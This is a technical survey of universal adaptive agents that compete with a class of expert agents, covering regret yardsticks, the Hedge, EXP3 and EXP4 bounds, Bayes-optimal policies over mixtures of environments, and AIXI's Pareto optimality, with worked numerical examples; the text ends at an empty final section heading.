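# Universal adaptive agents that compete with a class of expert agents: constructions, regret bounds and failures

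## The problem: many experts, one unknown environment

A universal adaptive agent is a decision-making system that does nearly as well as the best of a given set of specialist agents, called experts, in whichever situation it meets. The subject lies between learning theory and adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems whose behaviour the engineer does not fully know. Some experts are simple enough to count as novices, as de Farias and Megiddo remark in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*.

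*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) starts from problems an engineer can already solve, such as hitting a target with a cannon in known weather, getting through a maze with a map, or controlling a robot arm in a factory. Each has a harder version in which the knowledge is missing, such as the cannon without measuring equipment or the maze without a map. Suppose the designer has listed the environments the agent might meet, can assign a probability to each, and has already built a tailored agent for each one. The agent will face one of these environments, but the designer doesn't know which. The problem is to build a single agent whose behaviour stays as close as possible to that of the tailored agent, whichever environment it turns out to be.

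In principle, one could compute the ideal agent for an unknown environment, one that plans ahead for everything it might learn. Ortega and Braun point out that this is generally intractable even for toy problems, which is much of the appeal of reusing existing experts. Their Bayesian control rule draws an expert at random according to current belief and takes that expert's action.

### The interaction loop

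At each step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t} = a_1 o_1 r_1 \dots a_{t-1} o_{t-1} r_{t-1}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each next action given the history. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability $\mu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of each observation and reward given the history and the latest action. The probability of a history is the product of these probabilities over all its steps. The quantity of interest is $V_\mu^\pi(T)$, the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ over $T$ steps.

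This is essentially the model in Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. It allows the environment's response to depend on the complete history, not just on some current state, so it covers an opponent who holds grudges or a machine that wears out. When the environment $\mu$ is known, as in blackjack, the best policy can in principle be found by a finite calculation that averages over the possible observations and maximises over the possible actions, in the order in which they occur. This calculation isn't available for driving a car in the real world, because nobody can supply $\mu$.

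An environment is reactive if its later behaviour depends on the agent's earlier actions. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, by de Farias and Megiddo, illustrates this by comparing a commuter with an airline. The commuter's choice of route has a negligible effect on tomorrow's traffic, so the commuter mostly has a prediction problem. The airline's prices affect the market in which it will set its next prices, so the airline also has a control problem.

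### What "universal" refers to

An agent is universal only with respect to a class, which can be a class of environments or a class of experts. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) compares the two. A class of environments is a set of complete descriptions of how the world might behave, and guarantees for it usually assume that the true environment is in the set. A class of experts is a set of decision-makers. Guarantees for it can hold with no assumption about the world, but they only ensure that the universal agent does about as well as the best expert, however good or bad that expert is.

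One can go from environments to experts by computing the best policy for each environment. The reverse does not work, because a bare policy makes no predictions and so gives no grounds for deciding which world one is in. (Ortega and Braun's experts carry both parts, a policy and a prediction of what the environment will do, which is why belief can be updated by comparing predictions with observations.)

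In both cases the designer assigns each member a positive prior weight $w$, with the weights summing to at most 1. With $n$ members and no preference among them, each gets $1/n$. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, note that equal weights are impossible for an infinite list, since no uniform distribution on the natural numbers exists. Some experts must then start with much less weight than others. For environments, the weight usually expresses a degree of belief that this is the true one. For bare experts, it need not express a belief and serves more as an initial advantage.

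The most ambitious class contains every program for some fixed universal computer, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. The word "universal" comes from this class. Its drawback is that a good strategy that takes 500 bits to write down starts with weight $2^{-500}$, which Poland and Hutter call indistinguishable from zero in practice. The definition of a universal agent doesn't require such a class, though. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines its universal Bayesian agent relative to any chosen countable class and prior, so a set of two experts is enough.

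### Three yardsticks for regret

Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with some yardstick, summed over time. The choice of yardstick matters more than it may seem.

The informed optimum, $V_\mu^*(T) = \max_\pi V_\mu^\pi(T)$, is the reward of the best policy, the one someone would choose if they knew the true environment. Hutter calls this policy infeasible because the agent does not know the environment.

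The standalone yardstick is what the best expert would have earned had it been in control from the first step, $\max_e V_\mu^e(T)$, where $e$ ranges over the experts. It cannot exceed the informed optimum. The gap between the two measures how good the class is, and no method of combining experts removes it in general. Suppose the agent earns 1 for guessing a coin's face and 0 otherwise, the faces simply alternate, and the two experts are "always heads" and "always tails". Over 10,000 steps each expert earns 5,000 and the informed optimum is 10,000, so an agent with no regret on the standalone yardstick may still earn only half the available reward.

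The actual-history yardstick takes the history that the universal agent really produced and asks, at each step, what an expert's advice would have earned at that point:

$$\max_e \; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar r(h_{<t}, e),$$

where $\bar r(h_{<t}, e)$ is the average next reward if expert $e$ picks the action after history $h_{<t}$. Regret against this yardstick usually goes by the name of external regret. When the environment reacts, regret against the standalone yardstick goes by the name of policy regret. If the environment does not react, and the experts don't base their advice on the agent's own past actions, the two coincide.

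The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much they can differ. At each step, two players each cooperate or defect. With Poland and Hutter's payoffs, divided by 4 to fit between 0 and 1, a player earns 0.75 if both cooperate, 0.25 if both defect, 1 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The environment is an opponent that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's previous move. The two experts are "always cooperate" and "always defect". Two possible runs of 10,000 steps give the following results.

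| What the agent did | Earned | Informed optimum | Best expert, standalone | Best expert, actual history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defected | 2,500.75 | 7,500.25 | 7,500 | 2,500.75 |
| Always cooperated | 7,500 | 7,500.25 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

(The informed optimum is to cooperate until the last step and then defect, when the opponent can no longer retaliate.)

The agent that always defected has zero actual-history regret, because defecting is the best response to an opponent who keeps defecting. This measure doesn't account for the agent having caused those defections. The same run has a standalone regret of about 5,000. The cooperating run has no standalone regret, but its actual-history regret is 2,500 because defecting would have earned 0.25 more at every step. No policy could collect the 10,000 in the last cell from this opponent.

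Mixing the two behaviours cannot make both regrets small. If the agent cooperates in $k$ of the 10,000 steps, in any pattern, its actual-history regret is $k/4$ and its standalone regret is $5{,}000 - k/2$, to within one unit. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) state this conflict as a general theorem in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. In some environments with a memory of only a few steps, every sequence of actions that does well on one measure of regret has regret proportional to time on the other.

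The case against the actual-history yardstick is strong when the environment reacts to the agent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, observe that it describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent responds to the agent's real actions while the agent secretly plays different ones. An agent could also keep its regret low by forever repeating an action to which the opponent always responds by making every option equally bad, since its competitors would then look just as bad as it does. Recent work on reactive opponents has mostly moved to policy regret or variants of it. For example, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) treats policy regret as the natural benchmark for strategic opponents.

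Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also show that the clash goes away when both players use stable learning algorithms that keep actual-history regret low. An algorithm is stable if changing the last few rounds barely shifts its next move. Tit-for-tat is extremely unstable, since its next move depends entirely on the last round. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) object that stability rules out much of the responsiveness that makes repeated games interesting, and that the earlier work compares the learner only with constant actions. Their objection seems right for opponents who retaliate, but less important for a market of many slow learners.

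Another reason to prefer the actual-history yardstick is that the standalone one can be impossible to meet. If an early mistake has permanently changed the environment, even the best expert would now do badly, so comparing the agent with that expert in the agent's actual position fairly tests everything after the mistake. Poland and Hutter therefore use the actual-history yardstick, then look for conditions under which it agrees with the standalone one.

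### Where the cost comes from

The running example has 16 experts with equal prior weights of 1/16, 10,000 steps, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Total reward is therefore between 0 and 10,000, and a regret of 100 means an average loss of 0.01 per step. Poland and Hutter's experiments provide a class of this size. In a game with two moves per player, the last round has four possible outcomes, so there are $2^4 = 16$ tables that prescribe a move for each outcome. One of these tables always defects, and another copies the opponent's last move.

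The agent loses some reward while finding out which expert fits. Four yes-or-no answers would be enough to single out one expert in 16, but experience rarely gives answers that clear. Suppose the environment does not react to the agent's actions, and at each step the fitting expert earns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while the other fifteen earn 1 with probability 0.5. If the agent could see after every step what all 16 would have earned, 400 steps would usually be enough to identify the fitting expert, because each expert's average reward would be off by about 0.025, while the gap is 0.1. Following the wrong experts during those steps would lose the agent at most 40 units of expected reward.

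The agent loses more under bandit feedback, where it sees only the result of its own action and not of the alternatives. (The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where pulling one lever reveals nothing about the others.) If the experts all recommend different actions, the agent has to try them one at a time. Giving each a 400-step trial takes 6,400 steps and loses about 600 units. Trials of 100 steps lose only 150 units, but each average is then off by about 0.05, so one of the fifteen worse experts will often come out ahead by luck. Sticking with that expert for the remaining 8,400 steps loses another 840 units. The loss is smaller when the experts' recommendations overlap, because one result then counts for several of them.

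In a reactive environment, the missing information is harder to replace. Poland and Hutter point out that even a truthful report of what another expert would have earned on its own is not enough. The agent needs to know what that expert would earn if it took over now, after the actions the agent has already taken.

The remaining source of loss is damage the agent does while finding out which expert is best. Suppose the agent has been cooperating with tit-for-tat and hands control to "always defect" for a 100-step trial. It loses 50 units compared with continuing to cooperate, and 0.75 of that loss arrives one step after the trial, when the agent cooperates again and the opponent is still retaliating. A careless agent would attribute that 0.75 to whichever expert it tried next. Here the harm outlasts the trial by a single step, but it can be permanent. In an example from Arora, Dekel and Tewari,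 one particular first action leads to zero reward at every later step, and any other leads to full reward throughout. An agent that tosses a coin between two first actions, one of them the bad one, loses about 5,000 of the 10,000 units on average. The bad action is a trap, because no later learning can recover the loss. Even an agent that takes it has zero actual-history regret, because after that action no expert's advice would have earned anything either.

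## The cost when the agent's actions do not change the environment

Suppose the agent's actions don't affect what the environment does next, as with the commuter's traffic. Congestion on a network link is another example, as long as nobody reroutes traffic because of the forecasts (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025)). The standalone and actual-history yardsticks then give the same result, provided the experts' advice doesn't depend on the agent's past actions either. The agent still loses something by not knowing the right expert at the start, and how much it loses depends mostly on how losses work and how much the agent gets to see.

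### Prediction under logarithmic loss

Competing with the experts is easiest in pure prediction. At each step, the agent and every expert assign a probability to each possible next observation. Each then loses $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the observation that occurs. This logarithmic loss is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The loss is close to 0 for a confident and correct forecast, 0.69 nats for a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 nats for a probability of 0.01.

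Let $\rho_i(x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gave to the whole sequence of observations $x$, which is the product of its step-by-step probabilities. The Bayes mixture, as defined by Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, is the weighted sum $\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i \rho_i(x)$. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

$$\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\rho_i(x), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad -\ln \xi(x) \;\le\; -\ln \rho_i(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

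The logarithm turns products into sums, so the left side is the mixture's total loss, and the right side is the expert's total loss plus $\ln(1/w_i)$. With 16 equal weights, the extra cost is $\ln 16$, or 2.8 nats. It is the same after ten steps or ten million, and it holds for every possible sequence, even if all the experts are hopeless. (In that case the total loss can be enormous. *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance* (2020) gives this as the reason for studying regret instead.)

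No other way of predicting can do much better in the worst case. For example, four coin tosses have 16 possible outcomes, and each of 16 experts could be certain of a different one. The agent's probabilities for the 16 outcomes sum to 1, so at least one outcome gets 1/16 or less. If that outcome occurs, the agent's loss is at least $\ln 16$ and one expert's loss is zero. In general, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is exactly $\ln \sum_x \max_i \rho_i(x)$. This is $\ln N$ when $N$ experts give positive probability to entirely different sequences, less when their forecasts overlap, and zero when the experts are identical.

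When one of the experts is the true environment, $\ln(1/w)$ also limits how many bad predictions the mixture can make on average. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) restates a theorem of Hutter's that bounds the expected sum of the mixture's squared errors by this quantity. If there are two possible observations, each step at which the mixture's probabilities are off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the sum. With 16 equally weighted experts, the expected number of such steps is less than 139, however long the run.

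### Choosing an action: Hedge

Acting is more expensive, because an agent can average two probabilities but not a left turn and a right turn. Let the loss at each step be 1 minus the reward, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The agent follows one expert's advice and then sees what every expert would have lost. The standard method is Hedge, or exponential weights, which follows expert $i$ at step $t$ with probability

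$$p_t(i) = \frac{w_i\, e^{-\eta L_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\eta L_j}},$$

where $L_i$ is the expert's total loss before step $t$ and the learning rate $\eta > 0$ controls how fast the agent abandons experts that do badly. As Yang-Zhao and colleagues note, one can read these weights as posterior probabilities. Under logarithmic loss with $\eta = 1$ they are exactly that, since $e^{-L_i}$ is then the probability the expert gave to the past.

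The agent has to choose at random. If its choices were predictable, a list of losses written in advance could assign a loss of 1 to the expert it would follow in each round and 0 to the other fifteen. The agent would lose 10,000 in total, but at least one expert would lose no more than 625, because the same losses would be spread over 16 experts.

The proof of Hedge's guarantee follows the total weight $W = \sum_i w_i e^{-\eta L_i}$, which starts at 1. At each step, $W$ shrinks by a factor of at most $e^{-\eta \bar\ell + \eta^2/8}$, where $\bar\ell$ is the agent's expected loss at that step. (This is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities.) After $T$ steps, therefore, $W \le e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}$, where $L$ is the agent's total expected loss. But $W$ is also at least as large as any one of its terms, $w_i e^{-\eta L_i}$, just as in the argument for the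 Bayes mixture. Taking logarithms gives

$$L - L_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{w_i} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the earlier penalty divided by $\eta$. The second is the penalty for picking one expert at random instead of blending their forecasts. With equal weights, setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ makes the two terms equal and bounds the regret by $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. In the running example, $\eta$ is about 0.047, each term is about 59, and the bound is 118 units out of 10,000. This choice of $\eta$ requires knowing $T$ in advance. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), an agent that doesn't know $T$ can use a learning rate that falls over time, $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$, and guarantee regret of at most $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, which is 167 units here.

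It may seem odd that Hedge is not better than a crude trial period in easy cases. The 400-step trial described earlier lost at most 40 units, whereas Hedge with $\eta = 0.047$ loses about 59 in the same example, ignoring chance fluctuations. But the trial relies on the future resembling the first 400 steps. Suppose one expert earns 1 at each of those steps and nothing afterwards, while another does the reverse. An agent that commits after the trial then has a regret of at least 9,200, and Hedge's bound is still 118. (The yardstick here is one expert for the whole run. Keeping up with a best expert that changes costs more.)

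The same inequality also holds for unequal weights. An expert with weight $2^{-500}$ has $\ln(1/w) = 347$ nats, and if the designer tunes $\eta$ for such an expert, the regret bound is about 1,320 units over 10,000 steps. That is large, but it averages about 0.13 units per step, so an agent that sees every expert's loss can still compete with an expert whose prior weight is tiny.

*Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) bounds the regret from below using experts whose losses are independent fair coin flips. Any agent then has an expected loss of 5,000 units, but the luckiest expert's expected loss is lower. The expected gap is half the expected maximum of $N$ random walks, and for large $N$ and $T$ it approaches $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, with the same constant as in Hedge's bound. The paper's explicit formula is too loose to be useful for 16 experts,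 but calculating the gap directly gives about 88 units. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore between about 88 and 118 units.

This lower bound doesn't require the environment to be hostile or to change over time. But none of these experts is really better than the rest, so the 88 units reflect luck more than a failure to follow a better expert. They count as regret because regret compares the agent with the best expert chosen after the fact.

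The upper bound depends on the losses staying between 0 and 1. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) considers losses that are occasionally huge, where only the average of their size raised to the power $1+\epsilon$ is bounded. The worst-case regret then grows at least as fast as $T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}(\ln N)^{\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$. This is $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ for $\epsilon = 1$, but for $\epsilon = 1/2$ it grows with $T$ as $T^{2/3}$.

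### Bandit feedback: EXP3

Hedge needs a loss for every expert, so under bandit feedback the agent has to estimate the missing ones. If the agent chose option $i$ with probability $p(i)$ and lost $\ell$, it records $\ell/p(i)$ for that option and 0 for all the others. For example, if an option's true loss is 0.5 and the agent picks it one time in 16, the agent records 8 that time and 0 the other fifteen, which averages to 0.5. These importance-weighted estimates are right on average, but each one is very noisy.

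EXP3 is Hedge run on these estimates. Suppose each of the $N$ experts has its own action and always recommends it, like $N$ separate slot machines. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) bounds the regret with much the same proof as for Hedge. Because the estimates are noisy, the term $\eta T/8$ becomes $\eta N T/2$, and the best choice of $\eta$ gives a regret of at most $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$. With 16 experts this is 942 units, eight times the bound with full feedback.

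The best possible bound has no logarithm and scales as $\sqrt{NT}$, which is 400 units here. At least one of the 16 options gets no more than 625 of the 10,000 tries. After 625 tries, an average of zeros and ones is typically off by 0.02, so the agent can't reliably tell a success rate of 0.50 from one of 0.54. If it misses an advantage of 0.04 on all 10,000 tries, it loses 400 units.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi turn this argument into a proof that, for every agent, there is some set of options on which its regret is at least $\sqrt{NT}/20$. The proof assumes only that each option's rewards are independent coin flips with a fixed bias, and this time one option really is better. This simplified bound is 20 units in the running example, but the lemma behind it gives about 88. They also describe INF, a method by Audibert and Bubeck whose regret is at most of order $\sqrt{NT}$. The smallest regret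 an agent can guarantee therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt{NT}$, which is 400 in the running example, but these results don't guarantee a regret of exactly 400 there.

These bounds also apply only to the average over the agent's random draws, and a single run can go much worse when the agent divides by a very small probability. EXP3.P, a variant with more cautious estimates, guarantees a regret of at most $5.15\sqrt{TN\ln(N/\delta)}$ with probability $1-\delta$. In the running example, the bound that holds with 99% probability is about 5,600 units. A designer who gets only one run may find that figure more relevant than 942, though it is surely pessimistic.

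Small prior weights are a bigger problem under bandit feedback. An agent that tried experts in proportion to their weights would almost never try one with weight $2^{-500}$, and if it did, it would have to multiply the observed loss by $2^{500}$. Poland and Hutter deal with this by admitting experts gradually, so the agent always works with a finite pool whose weights are not too small.

### Experts that share actions: EXP4

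Different experts usually have actions in common, and EXP4 makes use of this overlap. The 16 tables for a two-move game, for instance, share just two actions. The agent averages the experts' recommendations, which may be probabilities, using its current weights, and draws an action from the result. It estimates the loss of each action as EXP3 does, and assigns each expert the average estimated loss of what it recommended. If the agent plays an action that had probability 0.25 and loses 1, every expert that recommended that action with certainty gets an estimated loss of 4, and those that recommended another with certainty get 0. The agent then updates the weights as in Hedge.

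The noise now depends on the number of actions $K$ rather than the number of experts $N$, so the bound is $\sqrt{2TK\ln N}$. (The theorem as displayed in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi swaps $N$ and $K$, but their proof gives this version.) For 16 experts and two actions, the bound is 333 units. A million experts would raise it only to 743, whereas EXP3's bound for even a thousand unrelated options exceeds the 10,000 units at stake.

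Much of the reduction in regret comes from hearing all the experts' advice before acting. *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* (2013) studies an agent that can consult only $M$ of the $N$ experts at each step, and gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{2T\min(K,M)(N/M)\ln N}$ for $K$ actions and $T$ steps. With two actions, 16 experts and 10,000 steps, the bound is 942 if the agent consults one expert per step, 666 if it consults four and 333 if it consults all 16. If each expert is slow or expensive to run, the designer has to weigh the time or money spent consulting more of them against the reduction in regret.

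The regret bound falls further when the experts agree. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) replaces $K$ with a measure of how much the experts' recommendations differ, averaged over the run. At each step this measure is at most $K-1$, and it is zero when all the experts make the same recommendation. If experts choosing between two actions all agree on nine steps out of ten, the main term of the bound shrinks by a factor of at least about three. However, the constant in front is over 100, so the result describes how regret scales but gives no useful figure for 10,000 steps.

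With only two actions, exactly one of which is right at each step, seeing the loss of one reveals the loss of the other, so the agent has full feedback. Sixteen experts who guess by tossing coins then reproduce the earlier construction, so no agent can guarantee less than about 88 units, compared with 333 for EXP4.

Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) prove in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that, with more actions, the worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$, which matches the best known upper bound. They divide the experts into about $K/2$ groups, each with its own pair of actions, and hide one slightly better expert in one of the groups. The agent can find this expert only by investigating the groups one after another, and each group takes a number of steps proportional to $\ln(N/K)/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the better expert's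 advantage.

The theorem requires at least twice as many experts as actions. It also requires an opponent that adapts the experts' advice to the agent's past choices, since a group's advice does not change until the agent plays one of that group's actions. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover environments that don't respond to the agent. For advice and losses fixed in advance, the best earlier lower bound that Chase and colleagues list for an unrestricted agent is a 2016 result by Seldin and Lugosi of order $\sqrt{TK\ln N/\ln K}$. Chase and colleagues conjecture that their own bound also holds in this setting. The two bounds differ by at most a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln K}$, so the difference matters little in practice.

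EXP4's guarantee still holds when the environment reacts to the agent's actions, but only for regret measured on the history that actually occurred. Low policy regret, which compares the agent with what an expert would have earned if followed from the start, requires other methods, such as leaving each expert in control for longer and longer periods.

A large class also takes more computing time. EXP4 updates $N$ weights at every step, so a million experts raise the regret bound only modestly but require a million updates per step. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) gives an algorithm that avoids this when the experts are fixed rules for choosing an action from the situation. Its computation grows polynomially in $T$, $K$ and $\ln N$, and its regret is within a logarithmic factor of $\sqrt{TK\ln N}$, whereas earlier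 methods of this kind had regret growing as $T^{2/3}$. These guarantees require that the situations are independent draws from a distribution the agent can sample, that the losses are fixed before play, and that the agent has a subroutine that computes the lowest total loss any rule in the class achieves on a given set of data.

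## The Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture of environments

In a reactive environment, an agent can aim for a stronger benchmark than EXP4 does if the designer gives it a full description of each candidate environment and not just advice. The agent can then predict how each candidate would react to any of its actions. Hutter analysed the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture of the candidates and compared it with the informed optimum, which is the best an agent could do if it knew the true environment.

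### Averaging the environments

Take a finite or countable class of environments $\nu$ that contains the true one, $\mu$, with prior weights $w_\nu$. The Bayes mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu \nu$ is the same as in prediction, except that the probabilities now also depend on the agent's actions. It is itself an environment, so the agent can plan in it as if it were the true one. The Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^\xi$ is the policy with the highest expected total reward in $\xi$. A policy's value in the mixture is also a weighted average,

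$$V_\xi^\pi(T) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi(T),$$

so $\pi^\xi$ is simply the policy with the best average score across the candidates.

The Bayes-optimal policy explores when doing so increases its expected total reward. Suppose the left of two levers always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 1 in one environment, which has prior weight 0.1, and always gives 0 in the other, which has weight 0.9. One pull of the right lever reveals which environment the agent is in. If the agent tries it first and then uses the better lever, its expected total reward over $T$ steps is $0.1T + 0.9 \times 0.5(T-1) = 0.55T - 0.45$. The left lever alone gives $0.5T$, so the test is worthwhile if more than nine steps remain. The agent needs no separate rule for exploration, because the expected total reward already includes the later reward it would gain from what it learns.

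The natural expert for each candidate environment is the optimal policy for that environment. With these experts, the standalone yardstick and the informed optimum coincide. But $\pi^\xi$ does more than choose among the experts. To identify the true environment, it may run a test that no expert would run, because each expert is designed for a single known environment.

### The value-difference lemma

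Hutter bounds the loss of $\pi^\xi$ by comparing it with any other policy $\tilde\pi$, which the agent doesn't need to know. Leaving out the $T$ for brevity, the argument is

$$w_\mu\big(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi^\xi}\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi^\xi}\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\big).$$

The first inequality holds because no policy beats the optimum. Every term of the sum is therefore at least zero, and the true environment's term cannot exceed the total. The second holds because $\pi^\xi$ has the highest average value, and so the lowest average loss. If $\tilde\pi$ comes within $D(T)$ of the optimum in every environment, the right side is at most $D(T)$, and dividing by $w_\mu$ gives

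$$V_\mu^*(T) - V_\mu^{\pi^\xi}(T) \;\le\; \frac{D(T)}{w_\mu}.$$

Not knowing the right expert added $\ln(1/w)$ to the loss for prediction under logarithmic loss, but here it multiplies the loss by $1/w$. This is because $\pi^\xi$ minimises the average loss, and nearly all of that loss can fall on one environment. Suppose there are 16 equally weighted environments and the first action settles the total reward for 10,000 steps. A cautious action yields 9,900 everywhere. A bolder one yields 10,000 in fifteen environments and 8,401 in the sixteenth. A third action yields 10,000 in the sixteenth and nothing elsewhere. The bolder action has the highest average, 0.06 units above the cautious one, so $\pi^\xi$ takes it. In the sixteenth environment it loses 1,599 units, almost 16 times the cautious policy's loss of 100.

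A policy, which may depend on $T$, is self-optimising for a class if, in every environment of the class, its average loss per step tends to zero as $T$ grows. Hutter's main theorem is that $\pi^\xi$ is self-optimising for a class whenever some policy is. This also holds for infinite classes, where the loss may shrink at a different speed in each environment. Some classes have no self-optimising policy, for example a pair of environments that each punish forever the first action that the other rewards.

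### Ergodic Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is an environment in which the probability of the next observation depends only on the latest observation, called the state, and the latest action. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. For example, a building is ergodic if a robot inside can always get from any room to any other, but not if a door locks permanently behind the robot.

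A crude policy is self-optimising for this class. It acts at random for the first $T^{2/3}$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed transitions, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. The random phase adds at most $T^{2/3}$ to the total loss. The estimation error is roughly one over the square root of the number of random steps, or $T^{-1/3}$. This error adds about $T^{-1/3}$ to the loss at each remaining step, or about $T^{2/3}$ in total. The average loss per step is therefore at most $c\,T^{-1/3}$, where $c$ depends on the environment. A finite class has a largest $c$, so by the lemma the average loss of $\pi^\xi$ also shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/3}$.

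This guarantee is weak over realistic lifetimes. With 16 equal weights, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $c = 1$, the crude policy loses at most 10,000 steps' worth of reward, while $\pi^\xi$ is guaranteed to lose at most 160,000. Over the 10,000 steps of the running example, the bound is about 7,400 of the 10,000 units available. Reducing the guaranteed loss to 1% of the reward would take about 4 billion steps.

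Even $c = 1$ is optimistic, because Hutter's argument relies on random actions eventually reaching every state. With 30 states and two actions, the argument guarantees only about a 1 in 540 million chance of reaching a given state within 29 steps, even if transitions are deterministic.

The Bayes-optimal policy has a worse guarantee for individual environments than the crude policy used in the proof, but the lemma also shows that its average loss across the 16 environments is at most 10,000. It can lose 160,000 in one environment only if it loses nothing in the other fifteen. A designer who believes the prior weights should therefore expect a loss of at most 10,000. The 160,000 figure matters to someone who wants a guarantee that holds whichever environment is the true one.

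These results concern an agent that knows its lifetime $T$ in advance. Hutter proves a similar theorem for an agent that runs forever, giving later rewards less weight. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, says that this theorem has caused "great confusion" about whose history counts. The comparison policies must do nearly as well as possible when they take over from the history that $\pi^\xi$ produced. A policy that does well only because of its own earlier exploration doesn't satisfy this condition. In an ergodic process, a comparison policy can ignore the past and explore everything afresh whenever it takes over.

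This new exploration must take up a negligible share of the future the agent cares about, so the agent has to look further ahead as it gets older. If the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/k^2$, about half of the remaining weight lies in the next $k$ steps, so the agent's horizon grows fast enough. Under the more common geometric discounting, if each step counts for 0.99 of the one before, half of the remaining weight always lies in the next 69 steps. Leike notes that the Bayes-optimal policy can fail under geometric discounting even in ergodic processes.

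Self-optimising policies also exist outside Markov decision processes. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) proves that one exists for any countable class of value-stable environments. Roughly, an environment is value-stable if an agent can recover quickly from any run of mistakes. Such environments may depend on the whole history.

### AIXI and Pareto optimality

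The largest class Hutter considers contains all programs, weighted by length as before, including those that can only approximate an environment's probabilities from below. The Bayes-optimal policy for the mixture over this class is called AIXI. It remains a reference point for theories of machine intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

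The self-optimising theorem doesn't cover AIXI, because AIXI's class of environments includes traps and so has no self-optimising policy. Even in a class without traps, an environment with weight $2^{-500}$ would multiply the loss bound by $2^{500}$, making the bound useless for any lifetime. Hedge's bound for an expert with the same weight was about 1,320 units over 10,000 steps, but it applies only to environments that don't react to the agent's actions.

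Pareto optimality is a weaker property, which Hutter proves $\pi^\xi$ has for every class. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. Since all the weights are positive, a policy that improved on $\pi^\xi$ in this way would also have a higher weighted average. This is impossible because $\pi^\xi$ maximizes that average.

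Hutter also proves a "balanced" version, in which any policy that earns more than $\pi^\xi$ in some environments must earn less in others by at least as much, after weighting. With 16 equally weighted environments, a policy that earns 100 more units than $\pi^\xi$ in one must earn at least 100 fewer in total across the other fifteen. Leike shows that this property is equivalent to having the highest weighted average, which is how $\pi^\xi$ is defined, so it gives no independent reason to want the policy.

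Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that ordinary Pareto optimality is trivial for AIXI's class of environments: every policy has it, including one that repeats the same action forever. Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ Pareto dominates $\pi$. The two must choose different actions at some history. A "buddy environment" reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ takes and 0 forever otherwise. A short program can do this, so the environment belongs to the class, and $\pi$ does better in it than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption. The argument fails for a class without such environments. For example, if the designer lists 16 arrangements of slot machines and one lever is the worst in all of them, always pulling that lever is not Pareto optimal.

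### When the agent stops exploring

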